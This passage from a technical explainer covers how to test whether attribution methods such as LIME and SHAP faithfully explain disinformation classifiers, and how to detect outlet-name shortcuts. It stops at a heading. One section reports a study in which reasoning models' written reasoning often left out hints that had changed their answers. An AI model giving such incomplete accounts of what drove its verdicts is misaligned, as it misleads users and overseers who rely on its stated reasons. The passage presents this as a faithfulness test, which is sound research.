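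In the three-sentence post from earlier, either of the insults B and C is enough for a score of 0.9, and without them the score is 0.1. The two measures give:

| Marked sentences | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 0 |

Marking B alone gives 0 on both measures, so B is enough for the verdict but not needed for it. Someone who looked only at comprehensiveness would think B is as irrelevant as A.

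The last row is also a problem, because marking the whole post does as well as marking only the insults. Comparisons must therefore fix how much text an explanation may mark. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. They also test random rankings of the words, since removing half of any article is likely to change the classifier's output. On film reviews averaging 774 tokens, about the length of a news article, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. Its sufficiency was 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random words. Without the random baseline, a reader might mistake a comprehensiveness of 0.058 for a small but real effect.

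Either measure can be negative. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports negative sufficiency on medical cases, where a small model was more confident after reading only the top-ranked words than after reading the full description. A correct mark in the arms article could easily have negative sufficiency too, since "puppet regime" may well get a higher score without the routine reporting around it.

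Some checks are too easy to be useful, such as whether the attributions add up to the change in score between an empty text and the full one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods whose attributions add up by design pass this check trivially. SHAP would pass even when its values badly mispredict the effect of an edit.

### The objection to cut-up text

The main objection to both measures is that they test the classifier on text unlike its training data. An article with passages removed, or three insults without the surrounding text, may get an unusual score for that reason alone. The fall in the score would then reflect the damage to the text as well as the loss of the marked passages.

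The way words are removed affects the comprehensiveness score. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* measured a comprehensiveness of 0.658 for Kernel SHAP when deleting words and 0.584 when replacing them with a mask token. A rival method scored 0.664 and 0.598, so the scores differed much more between ways of removing words than between the two methods.

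A dishonest developer could also exploit the fact that cut-up texts look unusual. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that recognises whether a text is whole or cut up, so that the model can respond differently to the fragments. On a set of medical articles, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 for the words LIME selected and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random words, while the model's accuracy on whole articles stayed the same. An auditor who sees high values should therefore ask for the score for random words as well.

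One reply to the objection is to fill the gaps with natural text. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examines a method that uses the language model BERT to generate likely replacements and averages the classifier's scores over them. The method works poorly for predictable words. In a film review that contains "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 98%, so the method mostly puts the same word back and the score barely changes. When Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer, the attributions of such words stayed close to zero, so the method would have rated them unimportant for any classifier. In news, words in set phrases such as "puppet regime" might be rated unimportant for the same reason.

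Pham and colleagues also found that the tests favour explanation methods that remove words in the same way the test does. They compared a method that deletes one word at a time with one that replaces words using BERT, and tracked the average score as they removed the top-ranked words, where lower is better. When the test deleted the words, the deletion method did better, scoring 0.424 against 0.473. When the test replaced them using BERT, the replacement method did better, scoring 0.492 against 0.507. A fair comparison should use at least two kinds of removal, and a ranking should count only if it holds under all of them.

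Another response is to retrain the classifier on the cut-up articles, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. If the marked words mattered, the new classifier should be less accurate. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on short film reviews fell from 92.7% to 74.6% after they removed the 10% of words that plain deletion ranked highest. It fell to 76.2% when they used the BERT-based ranking instead.

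Retraining without the marked words solves the problem of unfamiliar text, but it tests a different classifier. Suppose a disinformation classifier relies on outlet names, and researchers remove every name and retrain it. The new classifier may learn the outlets' house styles instead and be just as accurate, which would lead the researchers to conclude wrongly that the names hadn't mattered to the old one. Retraining measures how much the words add to the rest of the data, which is useful to someone building a dataset but not to a publisher appealing against a decision.

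For a single decision, the best check is probably to remove random passages of equal length for comparison, because this keeps the classifier the same and damages the text by a similar amount. If removing the three marked sentences lowers the score by 0.4 and removing three random ones usually lowers it by 0.05, damage alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop. The random sentences should come from similar positions in the article, since the opening may matter more than the rest.

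### Planting a cue whose effect is known

The results of these tests can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows what the classifier used. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data. They inserted invented tokens into copies of some training texts and set the labels to match, for example so that one token always appeared with the label "negative" and another with "positive". They then added the altered copies to the original dataset, making it 20% larger, and trained a classifier on the combined data.

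Two checks confirmed that the classifier used the planted tokens. It was almost 100% accurate on new texts that contained them, regardless of the rest of the text, while a classifier trained on the original data was right only half the time. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens first.

Bastings and colleagues also tried shortcuts that need two tokens. In one, a token counts only if a second one is also present. In the other, the order of the two tokens decides the label. The results for a BERT classifier on film reviews of about 200 words were as follows, where 1 means that the planted tokens always came top:

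| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from mask tokens | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zeros | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The simplest method did best, but on an older recurrent network it found only about half of the planted tokens in the two-token tests. The results for one kind of classifier therefore don't carry over to another. Small changes in settings also matter a great deal, as the two rows for integrated gradients show.

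To adapt this to disinformation, one could invent two outlets, insert their names into some training articles and label those articles by outlet. A method that failed to highlight the names would be a poor choice for finding real outlet names. It would also be worth planting two cues, either of which is enough to determine the label. Bastings and colleagues didn't test this case, and gradients should work poorly there, as they do with overlapping insults.

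Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a planted name is a single, perfectly reliable token, whereas real cues such as a sarcastic tone are spread over many words and are only sometimes reliable. The test also requires a retrained copy of the classifier, so it evaluates the explanation method rather than any particular explanation of the classifier already in use.

The reverse test is to add features that should not matter. Lourenço, Paes and Weyde (2026), in *Exploring Content and Social Connections of Fake News*, added random numbers to the inputs of a classifier for tweets, retrained it and counted how many of the random numbers the explanations selected. When the researchers added only a few, the explanations of a text-based version usually contained none, but the share rose steadily as they added more. Some of these selections may have been correct, because a classifier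 can learn chance patterns in random numbers.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels, so no token or position could be a good reason for any verdict. The attributions still followed patterns. A plain gradient method strongly favoured certain positions, especially the start of the text, and on BERT its scores were much more lopsided than LIME's.

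Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal this bias. The classifiers had learned nothing, so removing tokens hardly changed their scores, and both metrics were close to zero for all six methods. An auditor who gets values near zero from every method should therefore check whether the classifier works before blaming the explanations.

### When the methods disagree

Different methods can score the same word in opposite ways. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which "eastwood" got the highest score of any word from the gradient's length, the lowest from LIME, and one in between from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

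Some of this disagreement is less serious than it looks. For one negative review in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), LIME's top word was "then", while a method called HTA selected "bless", but both words come from the phrase "then God bless Steve Hawkes". Kamp and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods that selected different words often selected the same phrase. If an editor only needs to know which sentence to look at, comparing the methods by sentence is fairer.

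Kamp and colleagues' random-label experiments give some support for discarding a method that stands apart from the rest. In all six combinations of dataset and classifier, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it chose was also the most biased. For preferences among types of token, this was true in four of the six.

But a majority vote can be wrong. The usual outlier in those experiments was a plain gradient method, and a method of the same family was the best at finding planted tokens in Bastings and colleagues' BERT classifiers. The two results are compatible, because a gradient method may identify a decisive token when there is one and favor tokens in certain positions when there is none. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods are closely related, as LIME and Kernel SHAP are.

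Repeated runs can separate two kinds of instability. Rerunning LIME on the same classifier shows how much the explanation depends on the random choice of copies, and retraining the classifier with a different random seed shows how much it depends on randomness in training. Kamp and colleagues trained each model ten times. On a realistic task, detecting statements about causes, the explanations emphasised much the same parts of the text each time, and LIME was the most consistent method. If a new seed changes the marks on a news article but not the verdict, the marks may still be right for each version of the classifier, but they don't show what disinformation classifiers in general respond to.

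Kamp and colleagues also tested whether a sentence's position affects the marks. They joined three sentences about causes and presented them in all six possible orders. If one sentence is the strongest evidence, the marks should stay on it in every order. For BERT, the marks shifted slightly towards whichever sentence came last. The same test would work on routine paragraphs from a news article, provided they still made sense when rearranged.

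### Why word scores don't simply add up

The tests so far check whether a method marks the right text. Many explanations also give each word a number. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue that, because of how transformers are built, deleting a word worth +0.2 does not necessarily lower the score by 0.2, even though readers will naturally assume it does.

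An additive model gives each word a weight and sums the weights, so "perfect perfect" should count for twice as much as "perfect". But the attention weights in a transformer always add up to one, so attention computes an average, and averaging two identical vectors gives the same output as one. Leemann and colleagues prove that because of this, no transformer, however many layers it has, can match an additive model on all texts unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token.

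The proof leaves out the word-position information that real transformers receive. In principle, a network could use this information to count the words and undo the averaging, but Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of realistic size can't learn to do so. Their experiments support this. A BERT model gave both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" a log-odds of 2.5. It gave "worst" −2.6, "worst worst" −2.5 and "worst perfect" 0.0.

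They propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers. The value v is the log-odds the token would produce alone, and the importance s decides how much it counts next to other tokens:

F = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

With values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst" and equal importances, SLALOM predicts 2.5 for "perfect perfect" and −0.05 for "worst perfect", both of which are nearly right.

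SLALOM also handles the three-sentence post if we treat each sentence as a token. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are log-odds of 2.2 and −2.2, so B and C get a value of 2.2 and A gets −2.2. If the importance of B and C is 5 higher than that of A, SLALOM predicts about 0.90 for every version with an insult and 0.1 for A alone. A weighted sum could not produce these scores. However, SLALOM can't represent a classifier that flags a post only if it contains both insults, because each sentence alone would need a negative value and an average of negative values can't be positive. The same problem arises with "not bad", where two negative words make a positive phrase.

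Leemann and colleagues measured the fit on transformers trained with a vocabulary of ten words whose true effects were additive. The figures are mean squared errors in log-odds:

| Transformer | Linear model | Linear model with a weight for each position | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 6 layers | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

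SLALOM fitted better than the linear model, even though the latter had the same form as the rule that generated the data. The advantage was small for GPT-2. On real reviews, SLALOM predicted how randomly removing up to ten tokens would change the output, with up to 70% less error than the next-best method.

SLALOM did not rank words any better than SHAP, though. The two tied on average in a test that used only the ranking of the words. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the size of additive word scores, but a much weaker reason to distrust their ranking. A linear fit may still be accurate enough for small edits to one article, and one can check this by measuring its error. SLALOM also scores tokens one at a time, ignoring what phrases and sentences mean, and its tests used reviews, not news.

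### What the impossibility results rule out

SHAP values have a more general limitation, which doesn't depend on the classifier being a transformer. Consider three classifiers that all give the three-sentence post a score of 0.9 and a score of 0.1 once both insults are gone:

| How the classifier treats the insults | SHAP value of B | SHAP value of C | Score after deleting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
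| Each one adds 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The explanations are identical, but deleting B has no effect in the first case and removes the whole effect in the third. The publisher could not tell from the SHAP values which classifier had assessed the post.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a broader result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the total change in output and, for a sum of two models, equal the sum of the attributions for each. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, such attributions can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model responds when a feature changes.

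Some common uses of the numbers therefore need other evidence. A publisher can't tell from the numbers alone which edit would reverse the verdict. An auditor can't conclude from a value near zero that the classifier ignores the outlet's name, because the name might raise the score in some contexts and lower it in others, so that the effects cancel out. A developer can't infer from a positive value that the classifier would react the same way to a slightly different article.

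Despite the theorem, deleting B and rerunning the classifier distinguishes all three cases in the table with one extra query. SHAP values are still useful for choosing which of 30 sentences to delete first, as long as the evidence comes from the deletion rather than the SHAP value. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME because its weights needn't add up to the total change, but LIME has its own problems with overlapping passages and needs the same check.

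### Recent comparisons on news

In their comparison on fake news, Siwek and colleagues measured both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, replacing words with the padding symbol that normally fills up short articles:

| Network | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 |
| Recurrent | Integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 |
| Recurrent | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 |
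| Convolutional | Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 |
| Convolutional | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 |
| Convolutional | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 |

The marked words clearly mattered to the convolutional network, since blanking out about five of them was enough to reverse a verdict. The results for the recurrent network are hard to interpret. Removing all of SHAP's top words lowered the score by only 0.086, yet the average drop as they were removed one by one was 0.473. Either the score recovered as padding replaced more of the article, or the two measures used different numbers of words. Siwek and colleagues warn that padding may distort the results for this kind of network in particular. They don't report the effect of removing random words, so we can't tell whether that would have lowered the score by as much as 0.086.

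Comparisons of explanation methods on transformers mostly use AG News, a collection of news stories that classifiers sort by topic. *DeepFaith* (2025) ranks methods on ten measures of faithfulness. Feature ablation, which removes parts of the text and records the effect, had an average rank of 6.6 on a recurrent network and 8.5 on a transformer. The paper's own method only matched the best existing method on AG News but beat them all on film reviews. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports that its method was the most faithful for BERT on AG News, ahead of several methods based on attention and internal activations.

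New methods often do best on tests their designers chose, so these rankings are a weak guide to choosing one. Attribution is also easier for sorting stories into topics than for detecting disinformation, because a few words such as "striker" or "shares" can identify the topic. Anyone explaining a disinformation classifier should rerun the comparison on that classifier, with random passages included.

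### Reasons that a language model writes itself

A prompted language model can explain its verdict in fluent sentences, which are more persuasive than a list of weighted words. Siwek and colleagues note that such a model may justify a correct verdict with incorrect reasoning. Asking the model whether its stated reasons led to the verdict would only produce more text of the same kind, so a test has to change the input.

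In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are old as of late 2026, so the percentages may differ for current models. The models wrote their reasoning before their answers, so writing the reasons first does not guarantee that they are complete.

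The experiment is easy to repeat with news. One could give a model the same article twice, once under the name of a respected newspaper and once under the name of a known propaganda site. If the verdict changes and the rationale mentions only "emotive language", the rationale omits the source's name, which affected the verdict. To test the passages the rationale quotes, one can delete them and run the model again. If the verdict stays the same, those passages weren't necessary, though they could still have been sufficient on their own, like sentence B.

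Each version of the article needs several runs, because some verdicts change between runs on the same text, as they did in Lai's reruns of DeepSeek-V3.2. If the verdict reverses in 40% of runs with a quoted passage deleted and in 38% of reruns on the unaltered article, the passage probably had little effect.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with cheap tests that can reveal a basic fault, and to trust the numbers only at the end:

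1. **Rerun the classifier and the explanation on the unchanged article.** If the verdict changes, there is no stable decision to explain. If only the marks change, the method needs more copies of the article.
2. **Remove the marked passages, and compare the result with removing random ones of equal length.** If the score falls no further than it does for random passages, the marks are wrong or the rest of the article is enough for the same verdict.
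3. **Keep only the marked passages.** If the score holds up here and removing the passages had little effect, the article contains overlapping cues, as with B and C. If it collapses here and removing the passages had little effect, the marks are probably wrong, as with A. If it collapses here and removing the passages also lowered it sharply, they matter but depend on their context.
4. **Repeat both tests with natural replacements.** If the results change a great deal, the first ones may have come from the cut-up text, or the replacements may have preserved the cue.
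5. **Plant a cue in the training data of a copy of the classifier.** If the method misses it, the method is unsuitable for finding such cues in this kind of classifier, even if its marks on the article look sensible.
6. **Predict the effect of new edits from the attributions, then make the edits.** If the predictions are poor, the marks may still show which passages to check, but nobody should present the numbers as the effect of deleting them.

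## Finding out whether the classifier learned the news source

Suppose deleting an outlet's name from an article lowers the article's disinformation score from 0.9 to 0.3, while deleting random words changes almost nothing. An explanation that marked the name as important was faithful, but the classifier relied on a bad feature. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the dataset without being what the label stands for. The outlet's name is the most obvious shortcut in news data, and its house style is another that is much harder to spot.

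### Why outlet labels reward recognising the outlet

If every article inherits its outlet's label, a classifier can get the best possible score by recognising the outlet. Suppose a site rated unreliable has published 600 accurate articles and 400 false ones. A classifier that recognises the site gets all 1,000 labels right, while one that detects false claims perfectly gets only 400 right, so training would push a classifier away from detecting false claims. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example, in which a reliable *Daily Mail* report about a lawsuit was labelled "unreliable" even though it closely resembled the BBC's coverage.

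Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, states the problem more formally. An article has content c, which bears on whether it is true, and a provenance signature s, meaning the style and formatting that come from its publisher. The mutual information I(s; y) measures how much s reveals about the label y, and in these datasets it is far higher than in real use:

I(s; y) in the dataset ≫ I(s; y) in use

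When each outlet has a single label, no two articles from the same outlet have different labels. The dataset therefore doesn't favour a rule based on c over one based on s, and the classifier will learn whichever is easier. Adding more articles labelled the same way or using a larger network won't fix this.

Zhou and colleagues tested how easily a classifier can learn s. They gave each outlet an arbitrary label unrelated to its reliability and trained RoBERTa on titles and articles. It correctly classified 95.0% of other articles from the same outlets, compared with 96.9% when they used the real labels. RoBERTa can evidently recognise outlets from their text, but it may not rely on this ability when trained on the real labels, because it could learn signs of reliability instead. Checking this also requires testing it on outlets it has never seen.

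### Testing on new outlets

In a source-separated split, no outlet has articles in both the training set and the test set. Bašić and colleagues compared this with an ordinary random split of NELA-GT-2019. For each split they took 10,000 training articles, left out outlets with a "mixed" rating and balanced the two remaining labels, so guessing would be right half the time. They trained DistilBERT and a logistic regression, a linear model that here used TF-IDF weights for 30,000 words and short phrases. Zhou and colleagues had done much the same with the 2018 version of the dataset:

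| Study | Classifier | Accuracy, familiar outlets | Accuracy, new outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bašić and colleagues | Logistic regression | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| Bašić and colleagues | DistilBERT | 91.3% | 75.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Logistic regression, titles only | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa, titles only | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% |

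On articles from new outlets, DistilBERT's lead over guessing shrank from 41 points to 25, and it missed 35% of the unreliable articles, compared with 9% from familiar outlets. The logistic regression's lead shrank less, so the two models performed almost equally well. Bašić and colleagues suggest that a simple, readable model may be the better choice when the data is less biased.

That comparison used only one split of outlets between the training and test sets, though. Zhou and colleagues repeated their split five times, and the full RoBERTa model's accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% depending on which outlets were in the test set, so a gap of 0.9 points on a single split is far too small to rank two models.

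The drop in accuracy is only a rough measure of outlet recognition, because new outlets also cover different subjects. The remaining accuracy doesn't necessarily show that the classifier detects unreliable reporting, either. Zhou and colleagues found that RoBERTa did best on outlets that most resembled training outlets with the same label, so it may classify a new partisan site correctly just because the site resembles one it was trained on.

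Splitting the data by date is not a substitute for splitting it by source, because house style changes slowly and next year's articles from the same outlets are still easy to recognise. Zhou and colleagues took classifiers trained on 2018 news, tested them on each month of 2019, and saw no clear decline in performance over time.

### Why SHAP ranked the outlet names so low

Bašić and colleagues also asked whether an explanation method would have revealed the problem. They tested this on the logistic regression because its weights can be read directly. They ranked its features once by weight and once by mean absolute SHAP value over all articles, then compared the top 50 in each list.

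Only 18 features ranked in the top 50 both by weight and by SHAP. Seven outlet names ranked in the top 50 by weight but not by SHAP: "ap" (7th), "natural news" (9th), "cnsnews" (23rd), "breitbart" (30th), "msnbc" (41st), "cnn" (43rd) and "rt" (46th). The only outlet name in SHAP's top 50 was "tass", which ranked 3rd by weight and 30th by SHAP. Of the 32 features that were in SHAP's top 50 only, 20 were function words or combinations of them, including "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP failed to capture the source bias and might not be suitable for text.

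The arithmetic points to a less worrying explanation. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee arrive at the formula from the first section, the feature's weight times its distance from its average. Averaging the absolute values over all articles gives

size of the weight × average distance from the feature's average

The second factor is small for a rare word, because most articles don't contain it and so sit very close to its average of nearly zero. Suppose an outlet's name has a weight of 5 and appears in 1% of articles, with a TF-IDF value of 0.1 each time. "The" has a weight of only 0.5 but appears everywhere, and its value typically differs from its average by 0.04:

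| Word | Weight | Average absolute SHAP value, all articles | Typical size in articles with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet's name | 5.0 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| "the" | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.02 |

Over the whole collection, "the" looks twice as important as the name, but in the articles that contain the name, the name matters about 25 times as much as "the". Both rankings are correct, because the weights measure how strongly a word affects the score when it occurs, and the averages measure how much it moves scores across the collection. If Bašić and colleagues' software computed SHAP values this way, multiplying each weight by the word's average deviation should reproduce their SHAP ranking.

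The formula also explains a pattern they call impossible. In several cases, the same word was the top reason for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another, although its weight has only one sign. This can happen because a word's SHAP value changes sign when an article uses the word less than average. If "said" counts towards "reliable", hardly using it pushes an article towards "unreliable", and SHAP lists "said" as the reason.

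Someone who looked only at a chart of average SHAP values would have missed nearly all the outlet names. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) warn in *Explainable AI for Trees* that such averages mix up how strong an effect is with how common it is. They recommend plotting every case as a separate dot, so rare, strong effects stand out.

Dividing by the number of occurrences causes the opposite problem. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) point out in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that a word that occurs once and is marked once then gets the highest possible score. Working with Anchors, they instead compare a word's share of all marked occurrences with its share of all unmarked ones. *TopEx* (2023) sums absolute Shapley values with an adjustable weight that can remove the effect of frequency.

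An auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on outlet names can list the names and average each one's SHAP values over only the articles that contain it. Names that occur in very few articles need a separate check. The auditor can test these directly by deleting each name from the articles that contain it and rerunning the classifier.

The formula can't explain what Bašić and colleagues saw in DistilBERT, because DistilBERT isn't linear. They manually inspected several dozen SHAP explanations of its predictions. In a report on a figure skating championship, "skating" counted towards "unreliable" in the title and towards "reliable" in the first sentence. In another article, ten of the top 20 features were punctuation marks. Punctuation also seemed more prominent where DistilBERT was wrong. These patterns may be errors in the SHAP estimates, or the network may really behave this way.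 The deletion tests from the previous section would help to tell which.

### When the outlet's name is not the main clue

Deleting the sources' names may achieve very little. Verma examined a widely used collection of 44,898 articles, apparently the one used in the tests on fake headlines described earlier. All of its genuine articles come from Reuters, and 99.2% of them contain the agency's name, compared with 0.04% of the fake ones, so the name alone almost separates the two classes. Yet removing it lowered a logistic regression's F1 score only from 0.994 to 0.989. Removing duplicate articles as well lowered the score to 0.981.

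The rest of the signal is spread across hundreds of words. Reuters articles use "said" and the names of weekdays, while the fake articles contain "featured image" and "getty images", which are traces of web publishing. After Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights, the F1 score was still 0.926. Training on just 543 articles gave an F1 score of 0.933.

Bastings and colleagues note that highlighting important words works well for shortcuts made of particular words, such as a rating of "3 out of 10" in a film review, but may not be enough to reveal more abstract ones. If a classifier relies on an outlet's house style and that style is spread over hundreds of words, each word gets a small attribution, and an editor who reads the top 20 may see nothing wrong. Testing the classifier on new outlets can still expose its reliance on house style.

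Verma's collection doesn't allow a full source-separated split, because all its genuine articles come from one source. Verma separated topics instead, training on Reuters political news and testing on Reuters world news, with different categories of fake article in the training and test sets. A linear model's F1 score fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of this drop occurred because only 12% of the test articles were fake, but average precision, which measures how well the model ranks fake articles above genuine ones, also fell from 0.9995 to 0.948.

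DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random split but much worse on the topic split, where its F1 score was 0.259. Its recall and balanced accuracy imply that it labelled about 77% of the genuine world news as fake. Verma attributes the collapse in performance mainly to provenance. But the genuine articles in both the training and test sets came from Reuters, so I(s; y) can't fully explain the collapse, and DistilBERT probably learned a good deal about topic too. A better threshold would have raised its F1 score to about 0.80, but choosing it would have required labelled world news.

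The ordinary validation results showed no sign of a problem. DistilBERT's validation F1 score was 0.9995 because the validation articles came from the same categories as the training articles.

Other shortcuts could remain even after an auditor has dealt with outlet and topic. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) also considers sentiment, subjective style and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. An auditor can check for these before training by comparing their distributions across the two labels.

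### Replacing names with categories

González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, removed a shortcut from the classification of tweets about COVID-19. Their original RoBERTa classifier had a macro-F1 score (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 98.4 out of 100 on its own dataset.

SHAP showed that the classifier relied on "$" and "URL", which came from "$URL$", the placeholder that an earlier cleaning step had substituted for web links. The researchers then removed links, hashtags, emoticons and user names, and retrained the classifier. The most influential words were now ordinary ones, but they included "Rwanda", "Tanzania", "Nicaragua" and "Netflix", and mentioning these doesn't make a claim false. If a country appears in only a few tweets, mostly with one label, the classifier can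 easily learn to use its name as a shortcut for predicting that label.

They then used a second model to find named entities and replaced each with its category: PER for people, ORG for organisations, LOC for places and MISC for everything else. "Bolivia approved the use of chlorine dioxide" becomes "LOC approved the use of chlorine dioxide", which keeps the claim's form but hides the country. After retraining once more, they tested the classifier on two other collections of COVID-19 tweets, and repeated the whole experiment with each collection as the training set. The macro-F1 scores on outside data were:

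| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | CTF | 31.5 | 54.0 |
| Constraint | COVID-19 Fake News | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| CTF | Constraint | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| CTF | COVID-19 Fake News | 31.0 | 41.9 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | CTF | 54.2 | 52.9 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | Constraint | 25.4 | 66.7 |

The average rose from 37.2 to 56.8. González Silot and colleagues report an average improvement of 65.78%, but they count the rise from 30.95 to 41.89 as 1.29% instead of 35%. The correct average improvement is about 71%.

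Despite these percentages, the average score of 56.8 is still poor, because tossing a coin would score about 50 on collections this balanced. The lowest scores before the change, 25.4 and 26.1, are worse than giving every tweet the same label, which would score about 33. Those classifiers must have been wrong more often than right, perhaps because their shortcuts were associated with the opposite label in the new data.

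On familiar data, scores fell from 98.5 to 97.0 for Constraint and from 99.1 to 90.3 for COVID-19 Fake News, and stayed at 96.5 for CTF. The results on outside data don't show how much of the effect came from the cleaning and how much from replacing names.

Replacing text with a placeholder can still leave a clue to the class, as "$URL$" did in their first finding. If someone replaced "Reuters" with ORG at the start of every genuine article in Verma's collection, ORG in that position would identify the genuine articles just as well. Verma avoided this by deleting the whole dateline, including the name. Replacement works better where both classes contain similar entities. For example, it would make "Kiev" and "Kyiv" identical.

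### The 2026 hybrid model

Faye and colleagues took a different approach in 2026, adding features that should carry over to new outlets. Their hybrid model is the small network mentioned in the first section. It receives 300 numbers from fastText that summarise an article's words and 35 that describe its genre, topic and persuasion techniques, which other classifiers supply. They trained it on the English articles about the war in Ukraine and split the data in four ways:

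- **Random:** articles go into the training, validation and test sets by chance.
- **Sources:** each outlet appears in only one set.
- **Political:** the mainstream training articles come from left-leaning outlets and the test articles from right-leaning ones.
- **Credibility:** the mainstream training articles come from outlets with high credibility ratings and the test articles from outlets with low ones.

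Only the "Sources" split separates the propaganda sites as well. In the last two, propaganda articles go into each set at random, so the model is tested on articles from the same propaganda sites it was trained on.

Faye and colleagues compared the hybrid with a version that received only the 300 text numbers. On the random and political splits, the text-only version had an accuracy of 79.45% and an F1 score of 88.54. If a share p of the test articles is propaganda and a program calls everything propaganda, its accuracy and precision are both p and its recall is 1, so

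F1 = 2p / (1 + p) = 2 × 0.7945 / 1.7945 = 0.885

The text-only classifier's results are therefore the same as those of a program that always answers "propaganda". On the other two splits, its accuracy was 20.54% and its F1 score was zero, which is what a program that never answers "propaganda" would get. It didn't distinguish between the two kinds of article on any split. A classifier using word counts had reached 98.5% accuracy on a random split of the same collection in 2024, so the text does contain information that separates them, and something probably went wrong in training or testing.

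The same arithmetic shows how the hybrid did. Let a be the accuracy and t the share of all test articles that are correctly identified propaganda. Since F1 = 2t / (2t + 1 − a),

t = F1 × (1 − a) / [2(1 − F1)]

The rest of the accuracy, a − t, comes from mainstream articles, which make up 20.55% of the test set. On the random split, a is 0.7808 and F1 is 0.875, so t is 0.767. That leaves 0.0137, and 0.0137 / 0.2055 is about 7%. The hybrid recognised only about one mainstream article in 15. For all four splits:

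| Split | Accuracy | F1 | Propaganda recognised | Mainstream recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.08% | 87.50 | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| Sources | 79.45% | 88.37 | 98% | 7% | 52% |
| Political | 69.86% | 81.66 | 84% | 13% | 49% |
| Credibility | 79.45% | 86.95 | 86% | 53% | 70% |

A constant answer would give 50% in the last column, so the hybrid did clearly better only on the credibility split.

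This calculation is only approximate, because the printed figures are averages over five runs that could differ from one another, and F1 isn't a simple proportion. However, every figure fits whole numbers of articles in a test set of 73, with 58 propaganda and 15 mainstream articles, of which the hybrid recognised 1, 1, 2 and 8. A tenth of the English collection would be about 422 articles, so either the test sets were much smaller than described or the scores cover only part of them.

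Faye and colleagues call the hybrid the most robust version because it averaged an F1 score of 86.12, compared with 44.27 for the text-only version. But always answering "propaganda" would have averaged 88.54. The text-only version scored so low because its constant answer was the wrong one on two splits.

This also undermines their SHAP analysis. They averaged absolute SHAP values for each group of features and found that the text mattered most on the random split, persuasion techniques mattered most on the credibility split, and results on the other two splits were mixed. They conclude that the added features help the model generalise to new sources. On the source split, though, the model labelled nearly everything propaganda. SHAP can still show which inputs changed its scores, but those changes rarely led it to label a mainstream article correctly. Averaging absolute values also counts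 a feature as important when it pushes the score in the wrong direction. The credibility split offers some support for the claim that persuasion techniques help, since the model partly separated the two classes there, but it doesn't show that they help the model recognise unfamiliar propaganda sites.

### How to check a classifier

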